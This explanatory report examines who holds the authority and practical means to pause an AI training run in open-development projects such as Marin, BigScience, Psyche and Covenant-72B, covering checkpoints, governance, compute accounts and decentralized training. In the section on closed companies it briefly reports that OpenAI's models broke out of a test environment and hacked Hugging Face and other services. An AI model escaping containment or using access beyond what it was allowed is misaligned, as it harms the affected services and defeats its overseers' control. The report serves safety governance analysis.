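# Who decides to pause a training run when an AI model is developed in public

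## What is training in public, and what does pausing a run mean?

Training in public, or open development, means publishing an AI model's code, data, experiments and training records while the model is still being built. Most AI companies show outsiders very little until a model is ready for release, and many keep its inner workings private even then. If a company suspects partway through training that a model is becoming dangerous, it can order its staff to stop. In an open project, it is less clear who has the authority to give that order, or how much it would achieve once other people have the same materials.

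### Runs, weights and checkpoints

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts the next piece of a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that start as random values. A training run is the computation that sets them. At each step, computers pass a batch of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions (the loss), and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Runs last from days to months. Marin, an open lab started at Stanford University, trained a model with 32 billion weights in the summer of 2025. According to Marin's retrospective, that run took 192,000 steps and used about 6.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

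Developers call this long first stage pretraining. Post-training follows and often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards success. A developer can halt either stage.

The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which training can resume. A complete checkpoint also includes the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that uses measured errors to adjust the weights. In common optimizers, this state summarizes earlier training steps. AdamW, which Marin used for the 32B model, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent corrections and one of their squares. Training can resume from the weights alone, but the optimizer then has to rebuild these averages, and training may be unstable at first.

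Interrupting a run does almost no harm if there is a complete checkpoint. Marin has trained partly on preemptible machines, which a cloud provider can reclaim at short notice, so its runs have routinely had to stop and restart. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) reports that an earlier run, for a model with 8 billion weights, produced bit-for-bit identical results despite such interruptions and moves between types of hardware. Pausing is therefore technically easy, and the hard part is deciding to do it. A pause delays the run and may leave expensive computers idle, but it destroys nothing.

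### Open weights and open development

Many AI models that people call "open" become public only after training is finished. A model has open weights if anyone can download its finished weights, even if everything else stays private. Marin's retrospective reserves "open source" for models whose training code and training data are also public. By that standard, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma 3 have only open weights, while Marin's own models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models are open source. The retrospective describes openness as a spectrum, since some companies release weights along with substantial detail about how they trained them.

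Both labels describe a finished product, whereas open development concerns the time before the product exists. Kilaru and Hall describe an "open lab" that shares its data preparation methods, experiments, settings and training logs along with the model. Marin promises on its public profile to share all of this in real time, including its mistakes.

The timing of release matters a great deal for a pause. A company that plans to release open weights still keeps everything private during training, so it can halt the run or shelve the model much as a closed company would. A project in open development releases its code and data before anyone knows what the model can do.

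Marin is the fullest current example. It began in 2024 and has since moved from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models to Open Athena, a non-profit. Marin grew there from one full-time employee to ten in a year, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). Its largest model, with 535 billion weights, finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026).

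### One experiment in Marin

Marin's team divides its work into experiments, each of which tests an idea about how to build the model. Marin's guidelines for contributors set out the stages of an experiment, and experiment 1380, from the summer of 2025, shows them in practice. At the time, the 32B run's loss kept spiking and the team could not stop it. One possible remedy was to replace the optimizer.

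An experiment begins as an issue, a numbered public discussion page on GitHub, the website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Its author describes the proposed change, the size of the models, the amount of data, and the measurements that will be used to judge the result. The author also states a hypothesis or goal in advance, which Marin's developers call preregistration. Under the project's template, which SkillsMP reproduces, an issue should give enough context for someone working on language models at another lab to follow it. In experiment 1380, for example, the idea was that Muon, a newer optimizer, might steady the run without any change to the weights already learned.

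Some of these predictions are specific numbers. Before training a later model with 129 billion weights, the team posted a predicted final loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The size of a run is measured in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations, and this one used about 10²³. Hall reports that the result was within 1% of the prediction.

The next step is the configuration, the code and settings that define the run. The author submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that others review before it takes effect. The request must include a trial small enough for a single local graphics processor and a dry run of the full experiment that shows reviewers the estimated cost. If they approve, the full experiment goes ahead. Outsiders can submit changes too. Under Marin's instructions, newcomers use a review channel on Discord, a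 chat service, or tag a maintainer. For experiment 1380, the team gave Muon a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.002 and kept the old optimizer's schedule to avoid retuning everything.

Once a run starts, its measurements appear on Weights & Biases, a service that plots training curves, and the issue links to the plots so that anyone can follow. Onlookers also give advice. When the 32B model's loss was spiking, some told the team that the run was doomed and others thought the curves looked acceptable. Luca Soldaini, a researcher outside the project, suggested a way of skipping abnormal updates, and the team adopted it.

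The last stage is a written result, for failures as well as successes. The Muon run spiked a little later than its predecessor, then its loss began to climb, and the team abandoned it, remarking that Muon probably needed more tuning. This and another failed rescue persuaded them that the model's architecture was at fault. One of the conclusions in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* reads, in full, "not worth it compared to our heuristic version".

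Before launch, reviewers carefully check the code, the small trial and the cost, but they do not assess danger. The guidelines also do not provide for anyone to check during the run whether the model has acquired an ability that could help cause severe harm.

### Pausing, rolling back, cancelling, withholding

People use "pause" loosely for several different acts. Strictly, a pause halts a run and keeps the option of resuming it. The checkpoint stays on disk, and the run can continue from the next step as if it had never stopped.

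Rolling back means returning to an earlier checkpoint and training from there, usually with something changed. The computers may hardly stop. Marin's team went back to step 80,000 of the 32B run several times: once with a rebuilt optimizer state, once with Muon, and finally with a modified architecture that keeps certain internal values within bounds. The modified model took about 10 billion tokens to return to its earlier loss. The spikes then disappeared, and the run continued to step 160,000.

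Cancelling ends a line of training for good, as happened to the Muon attempt, but it does not erase anything by itself. The records of that attempt are still public, and somebody with the right files could resume it.

Withholding happens after training, when the developer has the weights but keeps them from some or all users. OpenAI did this internally in 2026, when staff trying out a model for long tasks saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts that the company paused access to the model, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The pause applied to use of the model, though reports of such an episode can easily read as if training had stopped.

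These differences matter in practice for safety. A pause gives the developer time to investigate. A rollback can discard a bad stretch of learning if nobody else has kept the later checkpoint. Withholding works only if the developer alone has the weights, which a project in open development may not be able to assume.

### Why runs stop

The 32B run also illustrates ordinary reasons for interrupting or redoing work. The most dramatic was instability, and another was limited resources. The run began on four groups of Google's TPU chips, dropped to three at step 18,500 as spare capacity ran out, and soon moved to a different, reserved machine.

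The team then found a fault in the data. In the final stage of training, when developers lower the learning rate and switch to better text, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. The team traced this to test questions in the training data. They had already corrected the software to drop the file containing them, but an old copy of the data was still on the cluster. The leaked questions were in a different format from the test, so training on them lowered the model's score instead of raising it. The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the stage with cleaner data and a better shuffling method.

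The remaining reason to pause a run is danger, which is the subject of this report. The retrospective on the 32B run describes no stop of that kind. Engineering stops are a useful precedent for how to pause a run, but a weak one for deciding whether to. When the loss spikes, everyone in the project wants a working model, and the fault is visible on a public graph. A dangerous capability, such as serious assistance with cyberattacks, can appear in a model that is training well. The loss curve will not reveal it, so somebody has to test for it. The people who would gain most from a stop are also mostly outside the project, while those inside bear the burden.

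### How two closed companies decided

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. The company gave two main reasons. In July its models had broken out of a test environment and, according to Fortune (2026), hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. There was also preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's internal safety rules. The statement uses "we" throughout and does not identify the person or committee that made the decision. For individual alarms, OpenAI does specify who should act. If monitoring software flags a likely breach of a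 critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already said by 30 July that the breach forced a pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but the public learned the scope and the reasons almost three weeks later, with a technical report still to follow.

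On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its makers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts the passage. The company delayed the run because it judged that its standards should be higher. Amodei wrote that no incident lay behind the decision, and he cited no test result. By the strict definition this was a postponed start, because the run had not begun, although the repost's title says "paused". Elsewhere in the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". One reader of the repost asked whether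 anybody could tell the delay from a natural gap between training cycles. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a sham, which is a fair point but weak verification. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Marin's models are some way behind these. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) places Snowball, which Marin released in October, nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weights models of similar size. The gap keeps the question hypothetical for now, but it may not for long. Paul Roetzer, founder of SmarterX, a firm that follows AI in business, expects open models as powerful as the ones OpenAI held back to appear within a year.

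### What changes when the run is public

Management at OpenAI and Anthropic can halt work on the company's computers and enforce the halt. Authority in an open project is more diffuse. Reviewers approve the code, a donor may supply the machines (as Google did for the 32B run), and volunteers and onlookers give advice. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one person kept that run going on most days in the summer of 2025. That person presumably had the practical ability to switch it off. But someone can easily have that ability when the project hasn't settled who holds the decision right, which is the recognised authority to make the choice.

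Findings also become public at once. If Marin's contributors tested for a dangerous capability under their ordinary rules, the hypothesis, method and result would all be on a public page, where people who want the capability could read them as easily as people who want to prevent it. OpenAI, by contrast, concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and published its statement eleven days later, which gave it time to tighten its controls.

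Finally, outsiders may be able to continue a paused run. They already have the code, the data and the settings, and if the project has published a recent checkpoint with its optimizer state, they can resume from the step where the run stopped. They still need computing power, which is expensive for a large run.

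## Who can stop the run in today's open projects?

In most of the 14 open language model projects studied in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, a small core of people had the final say while a model was in training. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from these projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia, which ranged from Meta's Llama to volunteer groups.

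The researchers first looked for projects on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts almost two million AI models. They searched for text-generation models that other developers had adapted more than 100 times, and kept the 250 with the most downloads. That list had no community-driven projects, so they added several they already knew about. Interviews typically lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered how people collaborate on a model, why they take part and how the project governs itself. One researcher coded each transcript by theme and another reviewed the codes. New themes had largely stopped appearing after ten interviews, but the team did seven more for variety.

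A sample chosen this way shows which arrangements exist, but not how common each one is. The researchers interviewed a single representative for most projects. One of the four authors also works for Hugging Face, which coordinated two of the projects in the study. The interviews dealt with governance in general. They record who has the final say over a model's design and development, and we can only infer, though fairly safely, that the same people could stop a run.

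### Who has the final say

Linåker and colleagues describe five organizational models. In a company-led project such as Llama or Hugging Face's SmolLM, the company's employees and contractors make the decisions. Outsiders can send requests through the project's public channels, but the company can ignore them. A pause would work much as it does at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Some of the other projects are each led by a single research institute. AI Singapore makes the SEA-LION models, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) makes OLMo, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence makes Aquila. Each institute has authority over its own model's development but relies on partners and donors, who gain some informal influence in return. These arrangements can involve a lot of paperwork. At AI Singapore, which belongs to the National University of Singapore, most outside contributors need a contract that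 sets out what they will do. This is slow, but it should leave little doubt about who is responsible for a run.

When several institutes share a project, partnership agreements usually settle who decides what. In OpenGPT-X, ten German organizations built a language model under the leadership of Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute. The grant agreement gave each partner a role. The Technical University of Dresden, for instance, handled evaluation and checkpoint procedures. Splitting the work could complicate a safety stop, because an evaluator in Dresden who found something alarming would presumably have had to take it to another institution before anyone halted training.

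The remaining projects are grassroots efforts, in which volunteers do much of the work. When a non-profit sponsors the project, a core group of people who work for the non-profit or are close to it makes the decisions. When a company sponsors it, governance tends to be more open, but the company still has a lot of influence and sometimes the final say. The two types can be hard to tell apart. Linåker and colleagues list Aya, a multilingual project with more than 3,000 contributors, under non-profit sponsorship in one place and company sponsorship in another. Either label is defensible because its sponsor, Cohere for AI, is the non-profit arm of a startup.

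Control is centralized largely for practical reasons. Pretraining needs scarce expertise and expensive computers, and its parts are so interdependent that an outsider can't easily work on one separately. After release, anyone can adapt the model or write a new test for it. Linåker and colleagues describe this change using the programmer Eric Raymond's contrast between software that a small group builds like a cathedral and software that grows like a bazaar. They found that an AI project is usually a cathedral during training and becomes a bazaar afterward.

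A safety pause would therefore come when the fewest people have control. That makes the pause easier to carry out, since only a handful of people have to agree, but outsiders also have the least influence when a pause could help them most.

### BigScience

The BigScience Workshop, which built the language model BLOOM, was more open to participants than most projects. Its organizers sent between 200 and 300 targeted invitations and then opened the project to everyone. Over 1,000 people joined, from 66 countries and more than 250 organizations. They divided into working groups on subjects such as data, modeling and organization, and coordinated across time zones on Slack. The French government subsidized the project's access to Jean Zay, a public supercomputer.

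The volunteers helped build BigScience's model but did not control the supercomputer. According to Linåker and colleagues, only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief science officer had the final say. The company also supplied much of the labor. Between 12 and 45 of its employees worked on the project full-time, and most of its staff took part in some way.

It was clear who could stop BLOOM's training run, but most BigScience members could not. If a working group had discovered partway through training that the model was acquiring a dangerous ability, it could have written up its findings and argued for a stop. Hugging Face's chief science officer would then have decided, and the company would have passed the decision on to the people who ran Jean Zay. If the company had refused to stop the run, the volunteers could have protested in public or stopped working,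 but the computation would have continued.

Under this arrangement, one company had both the authority to stop the run and the practical ability to do it, which is useful in an emergency. The weakness is that the decision depended entirely on the judgment of a company that had spent a great deal of staff time on the project.

Broad participation still gave BigScience things a small team would have struggled to get. One organizer told the interviewers about looking for recruits outside the usual networks, for example by asking who in South America might want to work on the project. The organizers also counted non-technical knowledge as expertise. Contributors used the project to learn skills and publish research, and they produced a public training dataset, ROOTS, along with the model. New collaborations still start in the project's Slack workspace. For a safety decision, the main benefit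 of such a group would be its range of knowledge. A thousand people from 66 countries are more likely than a dozen engineers to include someone who recognizes a harmful output in a particular language or field.

Governing BigScience by committee took time. A developer from EleutherAI, another open AI group, told the interviewers that it was "not a great way to govern a research project". The developer said that committees take a lot of work and, when a decision has to guide dozens of people, end up seeking compromise instead of real agreement. This is one person's impression, and the speaker had already chosen the opposite approach, since EleutherAI keeps central control of its most important software. But the criticism has some force for a pause, because a committee can compromise more easily over a dataset than over whether a run should continue tonight. BigScience partly avoided this problem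 because its committees could debate for as long as they liked and one person could still decide.

### EleutherAI, SpeakLeash and Ai2

EleutherAI, the non-profit behind the Pythia models, has no single procedure for making decisions. Its staff control GPT-NeoX, software for training models that dozens of organizations depend on in their daily work, and the LM Evaluation Harness, software for testing models that thousands depend on. A careless change to either could break many other people's systems. The staff welcome suggestions, the interviewee said, but "we are the decision makers". On other projects, EleutherAI lets volunteers organize themselves on its Discord server. When someone proposes a good idea that the staff have no time for, they sometimes ask that person to lead it as an official project. A volunteer could then have the right to decide whether to stop a run while the staff or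 a donor controls the computers, and the two would need to agree in advance on what happens in an emergency.

The SpeakLeash Foundation, which develops the Polish Bielik models, has about 100 active and 3,500 passive members on Discord. Its founders make the critical decisions about training. An internal team does most of this work because few people in Poland have the expertise, according to the foundation's interviewee. Volunteers have built tools for collecting data and have given over 60,000 answers to surveys about toxic language. Their answers help SpeakLeash judge what is harmful, but the founders decide whether to train.

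Ai2 illustrates the influence of funders. The Seattle technology news site GeekWire reports that Ai2 gets major funding from the Fund for Science and Technology, which belongs to the estate and charities of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen. His sister, Jody Allen, sits on Ai2's board. The US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia back a separate five-year, $152 million program. When chief executive Ali Farhadi left Ai2, board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that the board had to weigh whether philanthropic money was best spent trying to keep pace with the technology giants at the largest scale.

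A board that decides against very large models keeps some training runs from starting, but it doesn't stop any that are under way. Ai2 still trains models in the open. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five small base models that Ai2 released on 30 November 2026, the largest of which has 2.7 billion weights. Hilf's remarks were about cost and strategy, and nothing in them suggests that danger played a part. Funders can shape what a lab attempts over several years, but they are badly placed to respond quickly to a test result.

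### Marin's 32B run

Linåker and colleagues name Marin among the few projects that have opened development to a community before release, though it is not one of the 14 projects in the interview study. In the summer of 2025 it had hardly any organization. One person, the team's only full-time research engineer, kept the 32B run going while working mostly, according to the Google Open Source Blog, on other Marin projects. A few doctoral students gave guidance when they had time away from their dissertations.

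The engineer was probably David Hall, Marin's co-founder. Hall recalls that when Marin had one full-time employee, he could not take a vacation without staying connected. He also says the team "yolo'd the hypers" at launch, meaning they chose the run's main settings without careful tuning. This fitted Marin's usual approach at the time, which was to start with a solid recipe, measure everything and change course during the run if necessary. That approach led to the rollbacks, the rebuilt optimizer and the new architecture.

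In such a small team, there was little difference between having the authority to stop a run and being the person operating it. Google also had some power over runs, because it supplied the chips and could reclaim the preemptible ones.

A quick stop would have been easy to arrange, but someone would first have needed a reason to stop. Hall writes that one full-time person was not enough to look after a large run on improvised infrastructure, even when the only goal was to keep it going. That left little time to look for dangerous capabilities. According to Marin's model card for the 32B model, the document that accompanies its weights, the model has had no safety tuning or evaluation.

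### Marin's 535B run

Marin's next run at a new scale had far more people and money behind it. It began in August 2026, according to *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The article, published on 25 August, says the run had only recently started and was expected to last three months, though its headline (roughly, "535B model 'livestreams' three months of training") could easily be read to mean that three months had already passed.

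The model is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, in this case about 23 billion of 535 billion weights. Huxiu reports a plan for 18.75 trillion tokens and about 2.7×10²⁴ FLOP, on eleven of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, which are racks with 72 chips each. The token and FLOP figures are consistent, since the common estimate of six operations per active weight per token gives 2.6×10²⁴. The run was therefore around 27 times the size of Marin's earlier 129B run. Marin's own posts give a total of 18 trillion tokens, and Dial, who led the model's design, mentions 768 chips, slightly fewer than eleven full racks contain.

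Open Athena, a non-profit, officially announced the run on 2 September, about two weeks after it began. In the announcement, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), it thanked the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, for donating the computing power. It expected pretraining to finish on 1 December. Hall adds that the grant supports Marin's computing for the coming year and that the chips are at CoreWeave, a cloud company.

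Pretraining finished on 5 November, 26 days before that date, so by December 2026 there was no pretraining run left to pause. Huxiu had reported that post-training would come next. A stop at that point could affect post-training or the release of further checkpoints, but not the pretraining that gave the model most of its abilities.

Open Athena employs every engineer who works full-time on Marin, so Marin now resembles a conventional lab in that managers can tell staff to halt a run and expect them to do it. According to Hall's launch note, Larry Dial led the work on the architecture and training recipe and wrote the final specification. Will Held was responsible for much of the data and built the evaluations that showed whether the recipe was working. Isaac Hodes reduced a large set of experiments to a few questions that the team had to answer before launch, and Mark Muchane worked on the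 data pipeline and the low-level code that runs on the chips.

Hall missed the preparations because he was on a family vacation and then ill for weeks with chikungunya. He is proud that the project "barely missed a beat" without him. This is a clear improvement on the summer of 2025, when everything depended on one person, but a larger team makes it harder to tell from outside who could have called off the launch. Hall's list credits people for their work, and several of them could plausibly have had that power.

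### Plans for faults and delays

Dial describes the team's schedule as about 25 days to get the hardware working and prepare the run, about 80 days of training, and 15 days in reserve for delays. Each week before the launch, the team asked whether another week spent making the software faster would give a better model by December than starting immediately.

At 18 trillion tokens in 80 days, the model would train on about 225 billion tokens a day. A one-day pause would mean training on that many fewer tokens or finishing a day later. The reserve was just long enough for a two-week pause like the one OpenAI disclosed in August, provided nothing else went wrong, but much too short for a six-week delay like Anthropic's. Because the run ended early, Marin had more slack than it had planned for.

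Dial also thinks that a model meant to be everyone's first choice is worth little unless it equals the best available. Marin only wants to approach the frontier, so its model loses value gradually as quality declines. Dial uses this to argue for a cautious design that would certainly finish by December. The same reasoning suggests that Marin can pause more easily than a company in a race, since a model that arrives a month late, or with a little less training, still serves most of its purpose. But on this view a run that never finishes is a serious loss, so the team has a reason to resist any stop that might become permanent.

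Dial worried most about "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody notices until something breaks. To find them, he used the new hardware as much as possible in the month before launch and looked through many plots by hand. He found a calculation error that appeared in about one run in ten, and then only on one step in 10,000. He also found that a component that seemed healthy was close to instability. In a small test model, the largest spike in the size of the calculated weight updates was six times the median at the normal learning rate, but about 60 times the median when Dial raised the rate by a fifth.

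These examples all concern numerical faults. Looking for surprises would be just as useful for dangerous capabilities, which also tend to appear where nobody expects them, but someone would have to plot something other than losses and gradients.

There were several convenient times to do so during the run. The team changed how it spread the model's experts across the chips, altered the mixture of data and later moved to a second phase of data. It also increased the amount of text the model could handle at once, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 65,000. Someone has to decide that the run should continue after changes like these. A project could add a safety test to each of them with little delay, especially to the increase in context length, which makes a model more useful for long tasks.

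Between those points, the run needed little human attention. Hall reports that when hardware fails, the system recovers automatically and training continues. The team has an on-call rotation but has not needed a pager system to alert whoever is on duty. This works well for ordinary faults, but the correct response to a safety alarm may be to stay stopped, and someone has to hear the alarm first. OpenAI's paging rule for security alarms covers this step.

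Open Athena's announcement includes no safety condition for stopping the run, and Marin's guidelines likewise lack danger checks. Marin is not unusual. Linåker and colleagues write that safety considerations were "largely absent" from what they heard, apart from concerns about copyright and data licenses, and they call this striking when open models are approaching the abilities of closed ones.

Neither Marin's developers nor Linåker and colleagues give an example of an open project that paused a run because of a dangerous capability. This is weak evidence of how such a project would act if it faced the choice, because a team that doesn't test for dangerous capabilities is unlikely to find a reason to stop.

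### The levers

Without a written rule, the power to stop a run belongs in practice to whoever controls what the run needs. The most direct way to stop it is to close the compute account, which is the customer's account with the company or institution that owns the machines. Whoever can close that account can end the run without anyone else's agreement, and so can the owner of the machines. Marin's 535B run had one such owner, CoreWeave, whereas projects such as Psyche and Covenant-72B train on computers that many contributors provide.

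Launch credentials let a person start and cancel jobs on those machines. Marin assigns its jobs with Iris, a scheduler its team wrote. The system recovers from failures automatically, so it would probably treat switching off one machine as a hardware fault and resume training. To keep the run stopped, someone would have to cancel the job itself. The engineers on call presumably have the credentials to do this, and any of them could use the same credentials to restart the run.

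Merge rights, the power to accept changes into the shared code, are of limited use for pausing a run. A job that is already running has loaded its code, so rejecting new proposals doesn't affect it. A maintainer could, however, hold up a planned change to the data or the context length if it needed new code. Merge rights matter most before launch, when reviewers can refuse to approve an experiment.

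Funders have a slower form of control. The Huang Foundation donated the computing power and Open Athena pays the salaries, so Feuer describes Marin as a lab funded by a non-profit. Either funder could decline to support the next run. Whether the foundation could take back its gift during a run would depend on the terms of the grant.

Hosting matters once there are weights to publish. The weights of Marin's Snowball model are in Open Athena's account on Hugging Face, and Marin also has its own account there. The account holders and Hugging Face can take down files. That prevents new downloads from the official page, but it doesn't affect the training run or copies that people already have.

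The table sets out these levers for the 535B run, with comparisons from other projects. "Presumably" marks an inference from people's roles.

| Lever | Who holds it in Marin's 535B run | Elsewhere | Effect on a run in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute account | Presumably Open Athena; CoreWeave controls the machines | BigScience: Hugging Face was the only contact for the supercomputer's administrators | Stops it at once |
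| Launch credentials | Presumably Open Athena's engineers, including those on call | Marin 32B: presumably the one full-time engineer | Stops it at once; the same people can restart it |
| Merge rights | Marin's maintainers | EleutherAI: core staff, for its two main software libraries | None directly; can delay changes that need new code |
| Funding | Huang Foundation for computing, Open Athena for salaries | Ai2: Fund for Science and Technology, National Science Foundation, Nvidia | Usually none; can prevent the next run |
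| Model hosting | Presumably Open Athena and Marin, through their accounts; Hugging Face as the host | Ai2: its own Hugging Face account | None; limits new downloads of published weights |

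## Can a run on volunteers' computers be stopped?

When a project pools computers from many contributors over the internet, no single owner can end the run by withdrawing its computers, as CoreWeave could have done with Marin's 535B model, because the other contributors carry on. Anyone who wants to stop such a run has to work through whatever coordinates the contributors, usually a piece of software and the company that wrote it.

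These contributors are volunteers mainly in the sense that they can leave whenever they like. Some earn tokens for taking part, and the largest runs so far have used data-center chips.

### Training over the internet

When many chips train a model together, each chip or group of chips usually holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. After every batch, the copies exchange their updates and average them, which keeps them identical. Fast cables make this practical inside a data center, but over the internet the exchange would take up most of the time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a batch takes 4 seconds to process and an exchange takes 60, so the chips spend only about 6% of their time training.

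One remedy is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, each participant trains alone for up to 500 steps before a second optimizer combines the results. In the same example, this raises the share of time spent training to more than 97%. Another remedy is to send less data. Participants in Psyche, a network built by the startup Nous Research, exchange updates after every step but send only the strongest components, much as JPEG compression does with an image. They also start the next step while the previous step's results are still in transit.

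Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, combines both remedies. The paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run divided into rounds. Every participant, or peer, starts a round with the same weights and trains for 30 steps on its own data. Its software then subtracts the new weights from the old ones. The difference is the peer's update, which is as large as the model, so the software compresses it. It divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeps the 64 largest in each block and rounds those to two bits. This makes the update more than 146 times smaller. The software stores what it left out and adds most of that to the next update, so small changes still get through eventually.

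The peers then download one another's updates and all make the same calculation:

new weights = old weights − α × (average of the compressed updates)

Here α is a step size, which the team initially set to 1. Everyone starts from the same weights and applies the same updates, so they all end the round with the same model. A round took 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication. At that pace, training on 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 5,500 rounds, or 80 days.

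This design makes a pause easy to schedule, because the peers reach a natural stopping point every 21 minutes. It also gives every peer a complete, current copy of the model. If the network stops, any peer could continue training alone, though much more slowly.

### How a Psyche run halts itself

Psyche uses a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, to manage the routine parts of a run. Many independent computers execute the program and check one another's results, so none of them can quietly alter the record. Psyche's contract is called the coordinator and runs on the Solana blockchain. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, it keeps the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next and supplies random numbers that determine who trains on which data. The model is far too large for a blockchain, so participants send weights and updates directly to one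 another.

Those participants, called clients, are machines or groups of machines with graphics processors. Each client computes updates and applies those from the other clients. The coordinator picks some clients at random as witnesses, which confirm that the others have delivered their results. A separate data provider supplies the training text.

A run is divided into epochs of, for example, 500 steps. Each epoch goes through the same phases:

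1. **Waiting for members.** Training doesn't begin until a minimum number of clients have connected.
2. **Warmup.** Clients download the latest checkpoint from Hugging Face or from one another. If the number of clients drops below the minimum, the run returns to waiting.
3. **Training.** The coordinator issues a random seed, from which each client works out its share of the data. The clients compute their updates and exchange them.
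4. **Witnessing.** Witnesses send the coordinator compact proofs of the results they have seen. The run then continues with another training step or moves to cooldown.
5. **Cooldown.** Some of the clients save a checkpoint, and the run goes back to waiting.

A run enters cooldown when an epoch is complete, when too few clients remain, or when too few witnesses report (no quorum). Psyche also pauses and restarts an epoch that is unlikely to finish in a reasonable time because too many clients have gone offline. A single crash has little effect because the other clients report the missing machine, the coordinator removes it, and the remaining clients train on its data.

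These are all pauses in the strict sense, but none depends on what the model can do. Clients could still use the rules to stop the run over safety concerns. If 24 clients were training with a minimum of 16, the run would halt as soon as nine left. Leaving is easy, because Nous designed the epochs so that owners could move their machines to better-paid work at short notice. But if nine new clients joined, the coordinator would restart the run, whatever the others' reasons for leaving.

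It is less clear whether anyone can pause a Psyche run on command. *Democratizing AI* names no account with that power. But somebody must create each run and choose its minimum number of clients, and the developer of a Solana program normally keeps a key that can replace its code. In *Democratizing AI*, Nous does not say who holds these powers.

Nous Research controlled who could join the network. It described the first version as "permissioned", and *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* asked anyone who wanted to help train a model to email the company. Whoever controls admission can gradually stop a run by refusing to replace clients that leave.

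### How the Consilience run ended

The first large run on Psyche was Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights. Nous planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens, but the run seems to have ended after about 1.2 trillion, or 6% of the plan. The 1.2 trillion figure comes from Lidin and colleagues, who tested the latest public 40B checkpoint. That checkpoint was last updated on the Psyche Foundation's Hugging Face page on 14 August 2025.

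Nous explained its change of direction in an undated post, *The Next Phase of Psyche*. The company said Consilience had shown that training over the internet worked for a model of this size, and that it was now moving "from provability to performance". It planned to train several new models in parallel, starting with small experiments on mixtures of data. It would also use Psyche to train a version of its Hermes model from a ByteDance model with 36 billion weights.

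The post doesn't give an end date or call the run cancelled. Lidin and colleagues still described Consilience as "ongoing" in March 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Nous's announcement. Nous most likely stopped the run because the model was weak. In Lidin and colleagues' tests, it scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25%. Nothing in the announcement suggests a concern about danger.

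In the same post, Nous wrote that smart contracts coordinate runs on Psyche "with no human intermediary". That fairly describes the daily work, since no employee has to assign data or start the next step. But people at Nous chose Consilience's design and data, decided that it had served its purpose, and picked the models that replaced it. An automatic halt would have ended once enough clients returned, whereas Consilience apparently stayed stopped because the company had moved on to other models.

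Nous later made Psyche part of its ordinary production. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the company post-trained that model on 24 Psyche nodes in data centers. The Psyche version did better on a set of tests than a version Nous had already trained conventionally for comparison. If the network had been halted, Nous would still have had the complete conventional version.

Gensyn, another startup in this field, has also wound down its public training runs. Its RL Swarm software let people take part in reinforcement learning from computers across the internet. Gensyn now lists the software in an archive of "paused testnet products" that it no longer actively maintains, with a notice that "No official swarms are running at this time." The notice gives no reason. It doesn't rule out unofficial swarms run by other people, but Gensyn was evidently able to end its own.

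### Who could have stopped Covenant-72B?

Nous and Gensyn could end their networks' main runs because they were in charge of them. Covenant-72B is a harder test of whether a run can be stopped, because anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. Each peer needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. At least 70 different peers contributed during the run, with about 24 active at any time. The software used updates from at most 20 peers in each round, and from 16.9 on average.

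Covenant AI trained the model, Covenant-72B, on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in tokens for AI work. Bittensor is divided into subnets, each with its own task, and the run used Subnet 3. Because anyone could join and earn tokens, a participant could submit useless updates to collect the reward. A program called a validator therefore scored the updates and selected which ones to use.

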